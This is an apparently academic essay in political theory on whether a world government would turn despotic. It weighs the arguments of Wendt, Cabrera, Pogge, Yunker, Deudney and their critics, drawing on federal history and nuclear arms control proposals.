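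In Wendt's 2003 reply, the safeguard against despotism is equal recognition, however many matters the world state governs. An authority that only enforced peace but treated some peoples as inferiors would be an empire in his sense, and he would expect it to be despotic for as long as it lasted. In the lecture, he mentions narrow scope to calm his audience, but only when he defines a world state. To answer the charge of despotism, he relies on India, the violence of sovereign states, and the way a world state would arise. He expects it to form gradually and by consent, and today's states would refuse to join without checks and balances. His theory therefore doesn't support the idea that a world state is safe because it only enforces peace.

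### If the subjects cannot revolt

Wendt's reply to Kant depends on the claim that a despotic world state would not last. Without that claim, the reply shows only that a world state which treats people as equals would probably not be despotic. Wendt tests the claim by imagining that Germany, Italy and Japan had conquered the world in the Second World War. He argues that either the conquered peoples would have revolted and broken up the empire, or the conquerors would have come to recognise them, which would have made the empire a true world state.

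The conquered might instead have wanted to revolt and been unable to, or they might not have survived. Nazi Germany murdered millions of the people it ruled and planned to starve or deport tens of millions more in eastern Europe. If a regime kills the people it refuses to recognise, they cannot later revolt.

Wendt accepts that unequal orders have lasted for long periods. People may put their safety first or have learned to think that they deserve no better, and those who want to rebel may be unable to organise. He answers that people in these orders still have a real interest in recognition, which will motivate them once something awakens it, and that "in the long run" this interest undermines any system that denies them recognition. But people who want to revolt must also find one another without the rulers noticing, and then either defeat the rulers' soldiers or persuade them not to shoot.

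People struggling for recognition have often had help from outside. Sparta kept the people of Messenia as serfs, called helots, for centuries. They rebelled in the 460s BC after an earthquake but failed to free their country, which became independent only around 369 BC, after the Theban general Epaminondas led an army into Spartan territory. Wendt's own best example is decolonisation. In 1945 most of humankind lived under empires that did not recognise them as full subjects, and he reads their later independence as a victory in the struggle for recognition. It was, but it took place in a world of rival powers. The Second World War had drained Britain and France, and the Vietnamese forces that defeated France in 1954 had Chinese weapons. A world empire would have no neighbouring powers that could help its subjects rebel.

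The subjects of a world government would also have no other country to move to. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* lists the loss of emigration among the chief dangers of world government, and ranks global despotism as graver but less likely. People who leave a bad government deprive it of workers and taxes even if they never fight it.

Wendt's prediction that the empire will fall "in the long run" also depends on how the chance of a successful revolt changes over time. Suppose, for illustration, that this chance is a constant 1 per cent each year. The empire then has an even chance of falling within about 70 years. At 0.1 per cent, reaching an even chance takes almost 700 years. In both cases the empire falls eventually, as Wendt says. But the yearly chance could shrink as rulers improve their methods. If it starts at 1 per cent and shrinks by a twentieth of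 its value each year, the probability that the empire ever falls is only about 18 per cent. The prediction therefore requires that the chance of a successful revolt not shrink too fast, and a desire for recognition, however strong, can't guarantee that.

Wendt argues that a world state would be stable partly because it could prevent secession. This makes the difficulty worse, because an unjust world state could also stop its provinces from leaving. He adds that force alone would not hold a world state together forever, since force has failed to stop some existing states from breaking up.

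Wendt's proposal to keep national armies would help guard against despotism, because provinces with armies can rebel. But they can also rebel against a just world state, or fight one another for control of it, as Waltz feared. Subjects would pose less of a threat to an authority that had disarmed everybody else. They would pose none to Bostrom's singleton, which by definition can prevent any threat to its supremacy, so revolt offers no protection against it. The Hegelian master's dissatisfaction might still protect them, but only if the ruler cares what its subjects think of it.

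### Shannon on agency

Wendt is known as a founder of constructivism, the school of international relations which holds that shared ideas do much to shape what states want and do. Vaughn Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, accused him of abandoning it by calling a world state inevitable. Shannon argued that if people make the international system, they can also fail to make a world state, or unmake one, so a constructivist should call it only possible. He added that talk of inevitability draws attention away from the conditions that could bring a world state about.

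According to the shared abstract of Shannon and Wendt (2005), Wendt replied that thinking in terms of an end-state makes people more aware of how their daily actions help or hinder it. He said it also gives them hope of reaching that end-state and the belief that groups, like individuals, can decide their own fate. These may be good effects of believing the theory, but they don't show that it is true, and the belief that peoples decide their own fate seems to favour Shannon.

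The dispute matters for the charge of despotism because Wendt relies on history to remove the bad kind of world state. If Shannon is right, nothing guarantees that a Hegelian world state will replace an empire, and people who fear an empire have to prevent it themselves. Wendt had already conceded a related danger in 2003, that people who believe a world state is inevitable might use that belief to justify war on those who resist. He noted that Nazis and Bolsheviks committed some of their worst crimes in the name of such a faith.

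### Burns on the price of recognition

Timothy Burns, a political scientist at Baylor University, answered the lecture at the same event. Burns (2015), in *What's Wrong With a World State*, takes his first reason for opposing a world state from Winston Churchill's "finest hour" speech of June 1940. He says a world state would end such hours because nobody would have a country to defend against a dreadful enemy. This objection would apply to any authority that abolished war, however few its other rules, and equally to Kant's league if it worked. Accepting it would also mean that a great many people must risk death for the sake of other people's nobility.

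Burns reads Kant's warning as a fear that peoples would lose the power to govern themselves. Wendt thinks technology has made it possible to enforce law across the planet, which Kant doubted anyone could do, but Burns points out that the same technology makes it easier to rule people without their consent. He is not reassured by checks and balances either, because institutions work well only when educated people run them, and he thinks only national and religious traditions can give people the moral education they need. A minimal world state would leave schools and churches alone, so this last worry applies mainly to a comprehensive one.

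Burns's most interesting objection is that the guarantee of equal recognition, which is supposed to keep a world state from becoming despotic, would make it despotic. Old empires, he says, mostly left their subjects alone as long as they bowed when the emperor passed, but a state that exists to guarantee equal recognition has to be concerned with how people treat one another. It would forbid disrespect in private life as well as in public, watch for it, and break up the close religious and local communities that make unequal demands on their members. Burns sees the beginnings of this in British and Canadian laws against inciting hatred.

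This is an unfair description of Wendt's proposal. The lecture leaves culture to existing countries. The recognition that a Hegelian state must secure is first of all legal standing, which a court can protect without asking what people think of their neighbours. The British and Canadian laws are the work of sovereign states, and show what liberal democracies may do with powers that Wendt does not give to the world state.

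But Burns could have found better evidence in the 2003 article. People also want respect for what makes them different, and Wendt says such demands never end. These demands matter to a world state when a group asks for enforceable legal rights, or threatens to secede without them, and he thinks no one can predict which demands will take that form. A religious minority might ask for protection against insult, for example, or a people without a state might ask for schools in its own language. If the national government refused, the world state could enforce the claim and take on a new area of authority, or it could let the group secede. Otherwise it would have to hold the group by force, which by Wendt's own account would bring only temporary security.

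## Would a federal world government with protected rights avoid tyranny?

If a despotic world state can't be relied on to fall, the founders of a world state would have to design it to stay free. Luis Cabrera, a political scientist at Griffith University in Australia, has long argued for a world government that would be federal, democratic and committed to individual rights. Einstein wanted a world government to stop wars, but Cabrera's main concern is poverty. In *Political Theory of Global Justice*, Cabrera (2004) argued that people have strong obligations to those in other countries, and that uniting states under accountable institutions would help everyone lead a decent life. In *Global Citizenship As the Completion of Cosmopolitanism*, Cabrera (2008) notes that most people who think all human beings count equally do not conclude that there should be a world state, but he thinks that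 in practice only something like a global government would give everyone enough resources and opportunities.

### Why Cabrera distrusts sovereign states

In *Global Government Revisited* (2017), Cabrera doubts that a world of decent democracies would meet these obligations without a common government. He thinks sovereign states have three biases against outsiders, in addition to self-interest.

Leaders keep their jobs by pleasing voters and powerful groups at home, and foreigners can do little to them. States also have a recognised duty to put their own people first. Under the UN's "responsibility to protect" doctrine, a state's claim to freedom from intervention depends on how well it protects its own population, so a government that gave priority to the world's poor might be failing in its duty. Finally, states judge their own conduct. Cabrera argues that groups, like individuals, tend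 to rule in their own favour even when they believe they are being impartial. John Locke and James Madison thought this was a powerful reason to have a government, and Cabrera wants global institutions to judge impartially between states.

A world government would have no foreigners to neglect, but its leaders might still neglect a minority whose votes they didn't need. It would also be a neutral judge only in disputes between its members. If a province accused it of oppression, it would be judging its own case. Locke made this complaint about absolute monarchs, whose subjects, he thought, had no judge to appeal to. Cabrera's argument therefore requires courts that can rule against the world government and make it obey.

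### A government with a great deal to do

Cabrera's long list of rights includes food, health care, housing and education as well as fair trials, free speech and protection from torture. He would add a right against discrimination by birthplace, which would eventually mean much freer movement across borders. He counts about 1.5 billion people who lack adequate food, shelter, schooling, health care or other necessities. Giving each of them $3 a day would cost about $1.6 trillion a year, several times what rich countries spend on foreign aid.

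States and regions would do much of this work, because Cabrera adopts the principle of subsidiarity, that decisions should be made at the lowest appropriate level. But the central authority would still have to set standards, fund countries that cannot meet them, and overrule governments that refuse to.

The list of protected rights could also grow. Simon Caney, another defender of global democracy, argues that reasonable people disagree about rights, so global institutions should guarantee them only up to a threshold. According to Mukherjee's (2020) review of Cabrera's book *The Humble Cosmopolitan* (2020), Cabrera replies that these institutions cannot stop at a minimum and must also work over time towards rights that are still aspirations.

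Cabrera's world government would therefore be comprehensive, and by Waltz's reasoning it would be well worth capturing. Whoever controlled it could lawfully influence where people may live and how much the rich must pay to the poor. To answer the fear of tyranny, Cabrera has to show that a government with many powers can be safe if its constitution divides them well, since he cannot say that his government would do very little.

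### Divided power and the right to challenge it

Cabrera proposes parliaments at the state, regional and global levels, a professional civil service, and a global executive with a cabinet. A constitution would define their powers and list individual rights. He thinks direct election is more democratic, but he would accept some representatives appointed by national governments, as in the European Union, if states would not join otherwise.

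Cabrera relies most on giving people ways to contest decisions. In *The Humble Cosmopolitan*, he calls the present system politically arrogant because a state can dismiss complaints from outsiders, or from international bodies that speak up for its own citizens, without properly considering them. His main example is the Dalits, formerly called untouchables, at the bottom of India's caste system. Dalit activists have asked UN bodies, the European Parliament and the US Congress to press the Indian government to act against caste discrimination, and officials of India's ruling party have called them disloyal for it. Cabrera wants such people to have elections, a free press and formal means of challenge, such as lawsuits, petitions and ombudsmen, at every level of government. He supports proposals for a World Court of Human Rights.

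According to Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for a world parliament, Cabrera grants in the book that the "cure" could be worse than the disease. He answers that his scheme would spread authority across national, regional and global levels, so people could challenge power from several directions.

Cabrera would also spread armed force. *New Thinking on an Old Dream*, by the economist James Yunker (2015), quotes him as saying that the highest level of government need not monopolise legitimate force. Each region of the world would keep its own troops, and the centre might have a force for crises, including aggression by a region. Suppose there were six regions with equal armies and a central army of the same size. A tyrant at the centre could not subdue the regions without allies among them, so control of the centre would be less worth fighting for than Waltz feared. But five regions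 could still join the centre in oppressing the sixth, and the regional armies could also fight each other.

Cabrera thinks this arrangement could balance the capacity to protect rights against the capacity to threaten them if states eventually gave up their nuclear weapons. Yet Cabrera (2017), in *Author's Response to GTI Roundtable Global Government Revisited*, doubts that they would disarm before deep integration had given each some assurance of its safety. The world government would therefore have to spend a long time enforcing rights against members that could destroy it. It could probably compel a small state, but not a nuclear power, to stop a massacre.

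Cabrera's last safeguard is to move slowly. He values global government only as a means of protecting rights, and expects it to grow out of bodies such as the European Union and the African Union over a very long time. If these unions prove unstable or weaken rights, he says, that would be a reason to stop. Tanyi, in *Introduction*, describes how another advocate, the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, gave up on gradual progress because of climate change. Tännsjö now proposes that the UN Security Council stage a coup and set up a global despotism, which could become democratic later. If an emergency persuaded enough people to agree with Tännsjö, Cabrera's gradual process would end before anyone knew whether the institutions were safe.

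### Would a democratic constitution be enough?

The Great Transition Initiative, which first published Cabrera's essay, invited other scholars to respond. In *Contribution to GTI Roundtable Global Government Revisited*, Joan Cocks (2017) accepts his criticism of sovereign states but thinks he assumes too easily that a world government would behave ethically. She argues that a new constitution would not remove the people who now profit from coal and oil or kill their neighbours over religion, and that officials who already misunderstand the localities of one country would be writing rules for the whole planet. One person's voice, she adds, counts for less among 323 million Americans than in a city-state of 2,000, and would be swamped among 7.5 billion.

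Cabrera agrees that larger institutions would not automatically be ethical. He says political struggle would continue, but people whom the present system ignores would have more leverage in it. On the size of a world electorate, he points to India, where some 815 million people could vote. Few of them expect to change national policy alone, but they can join with others to influence it. This seems right up to a point, because a single vote already has almost no effect in a large country. People's influence depends on whether they can organise. That would be harder across the whole world than in India, though the Dalit campaigns show that some groups already manage it.

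Cocks also asks who would decide which level of government is appropriate. Cabrera treats subsidiarity as a guide for institutions, but Cocks expects people to fight over what it requires. Housing, for instance, looks like a local matter, but a city can keep migrants out by refusing to build, which affects a right that Cabrera wants to protect worldwide. If global courts settle such disputes, the world government will be deciding the limits of its own power, and central governments in federations have often gained powers over time. In reply, Cabrera recommends subsidiarity again without saying who would apply it.

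He also does not answer her remark that people persecuted by a world state would have nowhere to live freely. Free movement would help a Dalit escape a village or even a hostile national government, but not the world government.

Falk (2017), in another contribution to the roundtable, objects that Cabrera passes over how powerful states manipulated the responsibility to protect in 2011, when they called for action to defend Libyans against Muammar Gaddafi. The Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and the campaign ended with Gaddafi's overthrow. Falk thinks this partly explains why Russia and China later opposed using the doctrine in Syria. Cabrera could reply that a neutral global body would have been harder to manipulate than the Council. But a world government would need the same power to intervene, and governments that distrusted its motives could not veto an intervention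 unless the constitution let them. If it did, they could also block the rescue of people who really were in danger.

Mukherjee's doubts are closer to Cabrera's own example. The hero of *The Humble Cosmopolitan* is B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit lawyer who was the chief architect of India's constitution. That constitution guarantees equal rights, yet Mukherjee points out that violence against Dalits is still almost routine. Ambedkar himself called Indian democracy "only a top-dressing" on undemocratic soil, and warned that bad people could ruin a good constitution. Mukherjee also asks why citizens who don't regard foreigners as equals would obey global institutions that treat them as equals. Persuasion might change these citizens' minds in time, as Cabrera hopes. If it didn't, his world government would need more force, and the dispersed forces he proposes might be too weak.

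### Pogge's world without a supreme level

The German philosopher Thomas Pogge proposed a system with no supreme centre. In *Cosmopolitanism and Sovereignty* (1992), he argued that the authority concentrated in states should move to both larger and smaller political units. People would be citizens of a neighbourhood, a town, a province, a state, a region and the world, and none of these units would dominate the others. A world body might have the final say on weapons of mass destruction, for example, while provinces had the final say on schools. People would make each decision as locally as possible, so long as everyone it significantly affected had a fair chance to influence it. According to *New and Notable Publications*, a reading list from the World Government Research Network, Pogge later accepted the label "world government" for such a scheme.

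Cabrera also divides power between levels, but he thinks higher bodies must be able to make lower ones comply in order to secure everyone's core rights. Under Pogge's scheme, a higher body may be supreme on some matters and have no authority on others. Pogge's scheme protects better against a tyrant at the centre, because the tyrant would lawfully control only part of public life.

An objection that goes back to Hobbes is that someone must have final authority or disputes will end in violence. Pogge answers that constitutional democracies have divided supreme authority for two centuries and have worked well enough. A recent European dispute supports him. In 2020 Germany's constitutional court refused to accept a European Court of Justice ruling on the European Central Bank's bond purchases, holding that the European court had exceeded its powers. The European Commission began legal proceedings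 against Germany but dropped them after the German government gave assurances. The dispute ended without violence, even though it left open which court had final authority.

In the United States, however, a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people settled whether states could leave the Union to preserve slavery. Divided sovereignty works when both sides would rather leave a question open than fight over it. They may feel that way about bond purchases, but redistribution between continents could provoke a much more serious quarrel.

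Pogge's division of authority is also a legal one. A world body responsible for controlling weapons may end up with most of them, and could then ignore the provinces' final say on schools. To keep the levels of government equal in practice, a constitution would have to divide armed force as well as authority, which would make disarmament harder to enforce.

### Yunker's federation with an exit

Yunker agrees that an all-powerful world state would be too dangerous, and tries to make his federation easy to leave. He objects that under the typical plans of the years after the Second World War, poor countries would have dominated the legislature, no member could have withdrawn, and every member would have disarmed. Rich countries could therefore have ended up paying for a global welfare state without being able to vote it down or withdraw.

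In Yunker's Federal Union of Democratic Nations, each member would have a permanent right to secede. Members could keep whatever forces they liked, including nuclear weapons, because Yunker thinks a right to withdraw would mean little to a disarmed country. The Union would have its own nuclear-armed force, perhaps the size of Britain's or France's. National troops would wear the same uniform and formally belong to a common force, but in a serious conflict a member could use its own troops to regain its independence. Yunker admits that this does not fit the usual definition of a state. He suggests calling an organisation a state if it is resolved to hold its territory together by all means "short of civil war".

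The legislature would count every vote twice, weighting it first by the population of the representative's district and then by the revenue the district provides. A bill would need a majority, possibly 60 per cent, in both counts. Suppose rich districts had 15 per cent of the people and paid 60 per cent of the revenue. A bill to tax them heavily might win 85 per cent of the first count but only 40 per cent of the second, so it would fail. A bill to let rich countries exploit poor ones would fail in the population count. Yunker recognises that this system could cause deadlock, but says that states without a common government can deadlock too, and that members could always dissolve the Union peacefully.

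Yunker calls the Union a limited government, but he mainly limits its capacity and permanence. Its scope is fairly broad. The Union would levy taxes, explore space and run a global version of the Marshall Plan, under which rich countries would pay for machinery, training, roads and schools in poor ones. The Union would end the plan if living standards in poor countries had not risen dramatically after ten or fifteen years, or if the plan was significantly lowering living standards in rich countries.

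These safeguards would make a global tyranny much less likely, but they protect the strong better than the weak. A small, poor nation would have little weight in either count, and its army might not deter anyone. The safeguards also protect governments rather than their citizens. Yunker would admit countries that are not yet democratic, with no deadline for reform, in the hope that membership would press their leaders to change. If the Union pushed one of them to stop persecuting a minority, its government could leave, taking its army and the minority with it. Cabrera wants a world government above all to help such people, but it can't if their rulers may leave whenever it tries.

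### What existing federations can show

Supporters of world government often point to large federations, with some reason. Wendt's example of India shows that a federal democracy can be very large and diverse. A federal government can also protect people from local rulers. In 1957, President Eisenhower sent paratroopers to Little Rock, Arkansas, so that nine black students could attend a school that the state's governor had tried to keep white.

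But that protection came late. The US constitution has forbidden racial discrimination in voting since 1870, yet southern states kept most of their black citizens from voting for much of the following century. In India, the threat came from the central government, which declared an emergency under Indira Gandhi in 1975, suspended basic rights and jailed more than 100,000 people without trial. The Supreme Court ruled that the prisoners could not challenge their detention. Democracy returned only after Gandhi called an election in 1977 and lost it.

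Germany is the worst case. The Weimar Republic was a federation with a long list of constitutional rights. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, his government took four weeks to suspend the most important of them and about a year to abolish the state parliaments. It took foreign armies to end his rule in 1945, and many of the people who escaped him before then did so by reaching another country.

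Outsiders also helped to correct injustices in federations that stayed democratic. Cabrera recalls that the black American scholar W. E. B. Du Bois took evidence of racial repression to the United Nations in the 1940s. When the US Supreme Court considered school segregation in 1952, the federal government told it that discrimination was helping Soviet propaganda. The Dalit activists likewise appeal to bodies outside India. Cabrera would give people like them a higher court, which would help them against a national government. But anyone wronged by the world government would have no foreign parliament to petition, and no rival power would benefit from publicising the case.

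A world federation might be safer in one respect, because it would have no foreign enemies, which governments often use to justify repression. During the Second World War, for example, the United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens. A world government could not use that excuse, though Indira Gandhi's emergency shows that it could cite an "internal disturbance" instead. People could also still escape a bad member state by moving to another. Between 1910 and 1970, about six million black Americans left the South, most of them for northern and western cities. But people in a world federation could not move out of reach of a bad central government.

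Existing federations can't show how often a central government would go wrong without rivals or neighbours, because none has ever been without them. Cabrera's plan to learn from regional unions has the same problem. Studying the European Union can teach us a good deal about courts, parliaments and subsidiarity, but it has powerful neighbours, and its members can leave. No one could observe how a union behaves without outsiders until every country had joined. If Yunker's right of secession survived, members could still leave at that point, but so could any government that wanted to escape the world government's courts.

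## Can world order be secured without a world state, as Daniel Deudney argues?

Cabrera and Yunker each begin with a central government and then look for ways to keep it from becoming tyrannical. Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, agrees with advocates of a world state that separate states can no longer protect their people from nuclear war. But he wants states to restrain one another without giving their weapons to a higher authority.

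### Anarchy and hierarchy as dangers

In *Bounding Power*, Deudney (2007) argues that people are safe from violence when something restrains those who could hurt them. Under anarchy, nothing stops armed groups from attacking one another, and under hierarchy, where one party commands the rest, there may be nothing to restrain the commander. Deudney therefore considers the two extremes "fundamentally alike", although political thinkers have often offered one as the cure for the other. Locke similarly thought that a person at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 others is much worse off than someone at the mercy of 100,000 separate men.

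Deudney calls this view republican security theory, because he finds it in writers on republics from ancient Greece to the American founding. He thinks modern realists kept only part of it, studying the threat of war from other states but neglecting the threat of despotism at home.

Anarchy is more dangerous in some places than in others. Takashi Inoguchi (2008), reviewing *Bounding Power*, explains that some restraints on violence are material, such as a geographical barrier or a lack of advanced weapons, while people have to construct others. Two villages separated by a mountain range can safely ignore each other until one of them acquires aircraft. After that, they need to construct a restraint, such as an agreement or a common government.

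Better weapons enlarge the area within which anarchy is too dangerous. Campbell Craig, a historian of the nuclear age at Cardiff University, summarises Deudney's account of this process in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* (2019). States grew as weapons improved, until the Second World War overwhelmed states the size of France and left two superpowers the size of continents. Thermonuclear missiles then made even the superpowers too small to be secure, so that only the whole Earth is now large enough. Deudney does not conclude that the Earth needs a state, because he thinks there is a third kind of order besides anarchy and the state.

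### The Philadelphian system

Deudney calls world order without a world state a "negarchy", in which several parties can stop one another from using force and none commands the rest. The name refers to negative power, the power to prevent others from acting. In *The Philadelphian system*, Deudney (1995) cites the American politician John C. Calhoun, who distinguished this from the power to act.

Deudney's main example is the American union from 1787 to 1861, which he calls the Philadelphian system. He argues that it was neither a state by Weber's definition, because it had no monopoly of legitimate violence, nor a system of states, because its members had too little independence to count as sovereign.

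The union and its states restrained each other. The Constitution barred the states from making treaties, and from keeping troops in peacetime without Congress's consent. The states restrained the union through their militias, since the federal army was small. Madison estimated in 1788 that the largest army the union could support would be 25,000 to 30,000 men, and that it would face nearly half a million militiamen. When farmers in Pennsylvania rebelled against a whiskey tax in 1794, President Washington had to assemble militias from four states to put them down. Militiamen could also refuse to serve, as many in Massachusetts had done in 1786 when the state called on them to suppress a revolt of indebted farmers. Inside the federal government, only Congress could declare war, and every state had two votes in the Senate regardless of its population.

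These restraints protected governments from one another and protected white men who could vote or bear arms, but they did nothing for enslaved people, who numbered nearly four million by 1860. The Constitution required free states to return those who escaped, and the militias that were supposed to deter a federal tyrant also put down slave revolts. Native American nations were outside the union and had no veto over its wars against them. A negarchy protects the parties that have the power to say no, and a world order built on this principle might leave many people unprotected from their own governments.

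The early American union also ended in civil war. Deudney grants that it owed something to its time and place, but the way it failed still bears on his argument. In 1860 the federal army had only about 16,000 soldiers, so by Waltz's reasoning the states should have had little reason to fight for control of the centre. Yet seven southern states seceded before Abraham Lincoln took office, although he had promised to leave slavery alone where it already existed. They feared that a hostile majority might eventually act against slavery by lawful means, such as keeping it out of the western territories. A weak centre still seemed dangerous to them because it had authority over matters they cared about intensely. A union that dealt only with nuclear weapons would give its members fewer reasons of this kind to fight.

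### A government without foreign enemies

Deudney's most original argument about tyranny is based on a world government having no foreign enemies. In *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, Craig (2008) presents this argument as an answer to Kant. States keep armies and secret services because they fear other states, and their rulers use the same fear to justify heavy taxes, conscription, martial law and the suppression of dissent. A world government would have no such excuse. Its founders could leave out institutions for external defence, which would allow the government to remain small.

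American history offers some support. In *The Federalist*, Hamilton argued that Britain had kept its liberty partly because the sea protected it from invasion, so it did not need a large army at home. He thought a united America would have a similar advantage, while separate states would arm against each other and gradually lose their freedom. The Philadelphia convention also considered having two executives, modeled on the Roman consuls. According to Deudney, the delegates chose a single president because they thought an army in the field needed one commander. Founders of a world union would not have that reason to concentrate power in one person.

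Kant's claim that the danger of war moderates despots suggests the opposite. Both effects could be real, because Deudney is considering what founders would have to build, and Kant how rulers behave once they have power. Kant's worry would matter less if the world government never acquired much force, but if it acquired a great deal, the absence of rivals would leave its rulers less restrained.

Much therefore depends on whether a government without foreign enemies would do without the means of repression. Tokugawa Japan is an imperfect but useful test. From the 1640s to the 1850s the country fought no major foreign war, yet its rulers, the shoguns, controlled their subjects closely. They forbade Japanese people to travel abroad on pain of death. They made regional lords spend much of their time in the capital and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. The shoguns did this because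 they feared rivals at home. Unlike Deudney's union, their regime was a hierarchy from the start, because it began with victory in a civil war. But the case shows that a long absence of foreign threats does not by itself make a government mild.

An internal enemy can also supply the pretext, as Indira Gandhi's emergency showed. A world government could point to terrorists or separatists, and sometimes the threat would be real. In a 2024 chapter, *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, Deudney himself warns that cults, gangs or revolutionary movements might get nuclear weapons, and that measures against them have a "liberty fallout" that erodes individual rights. An authority responsible for keeping nuclear weapons from such groups could cite the danger indefinitely, because nobody can prove that no group is hiding a bomb.

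Craig went too far, then, when he wrote that no world government could plausibly demand emergency powers. The argument about means is stronger. A government can imprison dissidents with police and informers, but it needs heavier forces to subdue a province that has its own troops. If the founders never created those forces, a tyrant would have to build them first, and the provinces might notice in time.

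Deudney applies the same reasoning in reverse to space. In an interview, *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, Deudney (2016) previewed the argument of his 2020 book *Dark Skies*. If people settled other planets, he argues, Earth would have outside rivals and would have to unite against them and surround itself with weapons. He expects that the resulting world government would be very hierarchical, and he regards this as a reason not to colonise space.

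He also warns in the interview about giant orbital projects to supply energy or cool the climate. Even if their builders had peaceful aims, he says, such structures could threaten the whole planet, and it would be unrealistic to expect nobody to exploit this. He is surely right, but this weakens the argument about foreign enemies, because a world government might acquire overwhelming force as a by-product of some useful task, without having an enemy or planning to oppress anyone.

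### Why Deudney rejects even a minimal world state

Readers have sometimes taken Deudney for an advocate of a world state. In a 2008 essay, Craig called both him and Wendt "world-state theorists", and the vocabulary of *Bounding Power* encourages that reading. According to Craig, the book proposes a "fully nonhierarchical, fully republican, world federal government", and Princeton University Press writes in its summary that "mutually restraining world government is now necessary for security".

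In the 2016 interview, Deudney expected an exit from anarchy into some form of authoritative world government, but he denied that this had to be a world state with centralised authority and force. He argued that states have usually formed when one group conquered its neighbours or when several groups united against an outsider. Nuclear weapons now block conquest because countries can destroy one another far more easily than they can conquer one another. There is also no outsider for the whole Earth to unite against. Deudney concluded that any exit from anarchy would consist of mutual restraints that slowly gain authority while states reduce their arsenals and make them slower to use.

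Deudney's later work is less about government and more about arms control. Craig quotes a paper in which Deudney writes that arms control, if states completed it, would take them out of anarchy but "not entail the erection of a world state". All states, even the strongest, would depend on the arms control regime for their safety. In the 2024 chapter, Deudney calls for a union that is "confederal, not federal", meaning that members could withdraw. The union would forbid anyone to possess nuclear weapons ready for use, and ideally no international body would have more than minimal armed force.

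Deudney therefore does not defend a minimal world state. His chapter describes the "minimal world federalists" of the 1940s, who wanted a state with a monopoly of nuclear weapons and nothing else. He says that they and other advocates of a world state proposed many checks and balances to prevent despotism, but that none seemed strong enough to rely on. His own union would deal with almost as few matters as their state, regulating only the most destructive weapons and the places from which states could use them, such as the oceans and orbital space. But it could not overrule its members by force, and they could leave it more easily.

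### How a nuclear union would work

Deudney calls his alternative to a world state "whole earth security". Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, and he estimates that the world's whole stock would roughly fill a school gymnasium. States would first count this material and stop producing plutonium for weapons. They would later dismantle all deployed weapons and get rid of most of the stock. But each nuclear power would keep the means to rebuild some weapons, at isolated and heavily defended sites. These sites would be alike in every country, and member states would monitor one another's sites.

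Suppose every nuclear power needed three months to rebuild its weapons. If one began, the others would see the activity and could begin too. The first would gain a lead of perhaps a few days, and the others' sites would be defended, so it could not easily destroy them in that time. Knowing this, it would have little reason to start. States could restrain one another without a world army, and a frightened leader would have three months to calm down, whereas today a missile can arrive in under an hour.

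This arrangement could work well in quiet times. In a crisis, though, each government might begin to rebuild its weapons because it feared another was about to, and a single hidden bomb would undermine the arrangement.

Deudney would add restraints within each country. A US president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent, and Deudney thinks nuclear arsenals have made their owners more monarchic and secretive. He would require several authorities to agree before a country used a nuclear weapon. States would make matching changes to their constitutions, and leaders who broke the rules would face trial. Laboratories would be open to foreign scientists, an idea he takes from the physicist Niels Bohr. Schools would teach what nuclear weapons do. Leaders would meet regularly to swear loyalty to the union, and he suggests they might even set off a bomb in a remote place and watch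 from as close as is safe.

Deudney wants to secure world order "without building and empowering a general enforcer of restraint", so members would have to enforce the rules against themselves and each other. Experience with international courts is not encouraging. In 2023 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin. The next year he visited Mongolia, a member of the court, and the Mongolian government did not arrest him. A leader who stayed at home, where he controlled the police, would be even less likely to be arrested.

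The right to withdraw raises Wendt's objection that a state can leave a league and rearm. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. Under Deudney's union, the other nuclear powers could respond by rebuilding their own weapons. That would return the world to its present situation, which is bad, but the world could recover from it, and it might not recover from a failed world state. This seems to me the best reason to prefer Deudney's proposal, if states could be brought to accept it.

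### Would the United States run it?

Craig doubts Deudney's claim that world order can be secured without a world state. *The nuclear condition in the twenty-first century* (Beardsworth, Behr and Luke 2019) introduced a journal issue with articles by both men and noted their disagreement. Craig had presented the argument about foreign enemies sympathetically in 2008, but in his article for the issue he argued that Deudney's order would amount to a *Pax Americana*, a peace under American domination, and that Russia and China would refuse to join.

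Craig's case relies partly on a 2012 paper in which Deudney and the political scientist John Ikenberry urged the United States to strengthen global institutions and promote democracy, aiming for a "worldwide triumph of the liberal vision". Craig adds that only the United States has the resources and influence to set up a liberal world order. He recalls that Stalin rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy because he believed Americans would control the agency. Craig thinks Stalin saw that what matters about a world authority is who actually runs it. Craig is also confident that the United States would not disarm if Russian and Chinese officials dominated the new regime.

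If Russia and China stayed out, the remaining members would still have nuclear-armed enemies. They would need armies, secrecy and a strong central command, so the order would become hierarchical. Deudney's own argument implies this problem, because his world government can be small only if it has no outside enemies, which requires every great power to join. Craig sees two ways to bring the holdouts in. The members could wait for them to become liberal, but that might never happen, and Deudney considers the problem urgent. Or the United States could seek enough nuclear superiority to force the others to submit, but that would risk the war the order is meant to prevent and, if it succeeded, would produce an American world state.

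More recent events have strengthened the claim that the present American-led order will not simply grow into a universal one. *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) argues that NATO gives its members security against nuclear-armed adversaries, but that avoiding catastrophe requires security with them. Lewis-Jones wants the great powers to restore their relations and replace the American-led order with a system of common security.

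Deudney does not discuss Craig's article in the 2024 chapter, but the chapter contains the beginnings of a reply. Stalin's question is a weaker objection to a union with no central arsenal. If Russian inspectors watch American sites and American inspectors watch identical Russian sites, neither side has to trust an agency that the other might control. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 worked roughly this way. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 2,600 missiles between them, and each sent inspectors to the other's bases.

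Deudney also points out that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and greatly strengthen the United Nations. Gorbachev and his advisers justified this in Marxist terms, treating humanity as the universal class whose interests the party should serve. Illiberal states can therefore have their own reasons for deep arms control. Deudney does not assume that the United States would lead. He said in the interview that it had in many ways become the "major obstacle" to reforming world order, and in the chapter he criticises it for leaving several arms control treaties.

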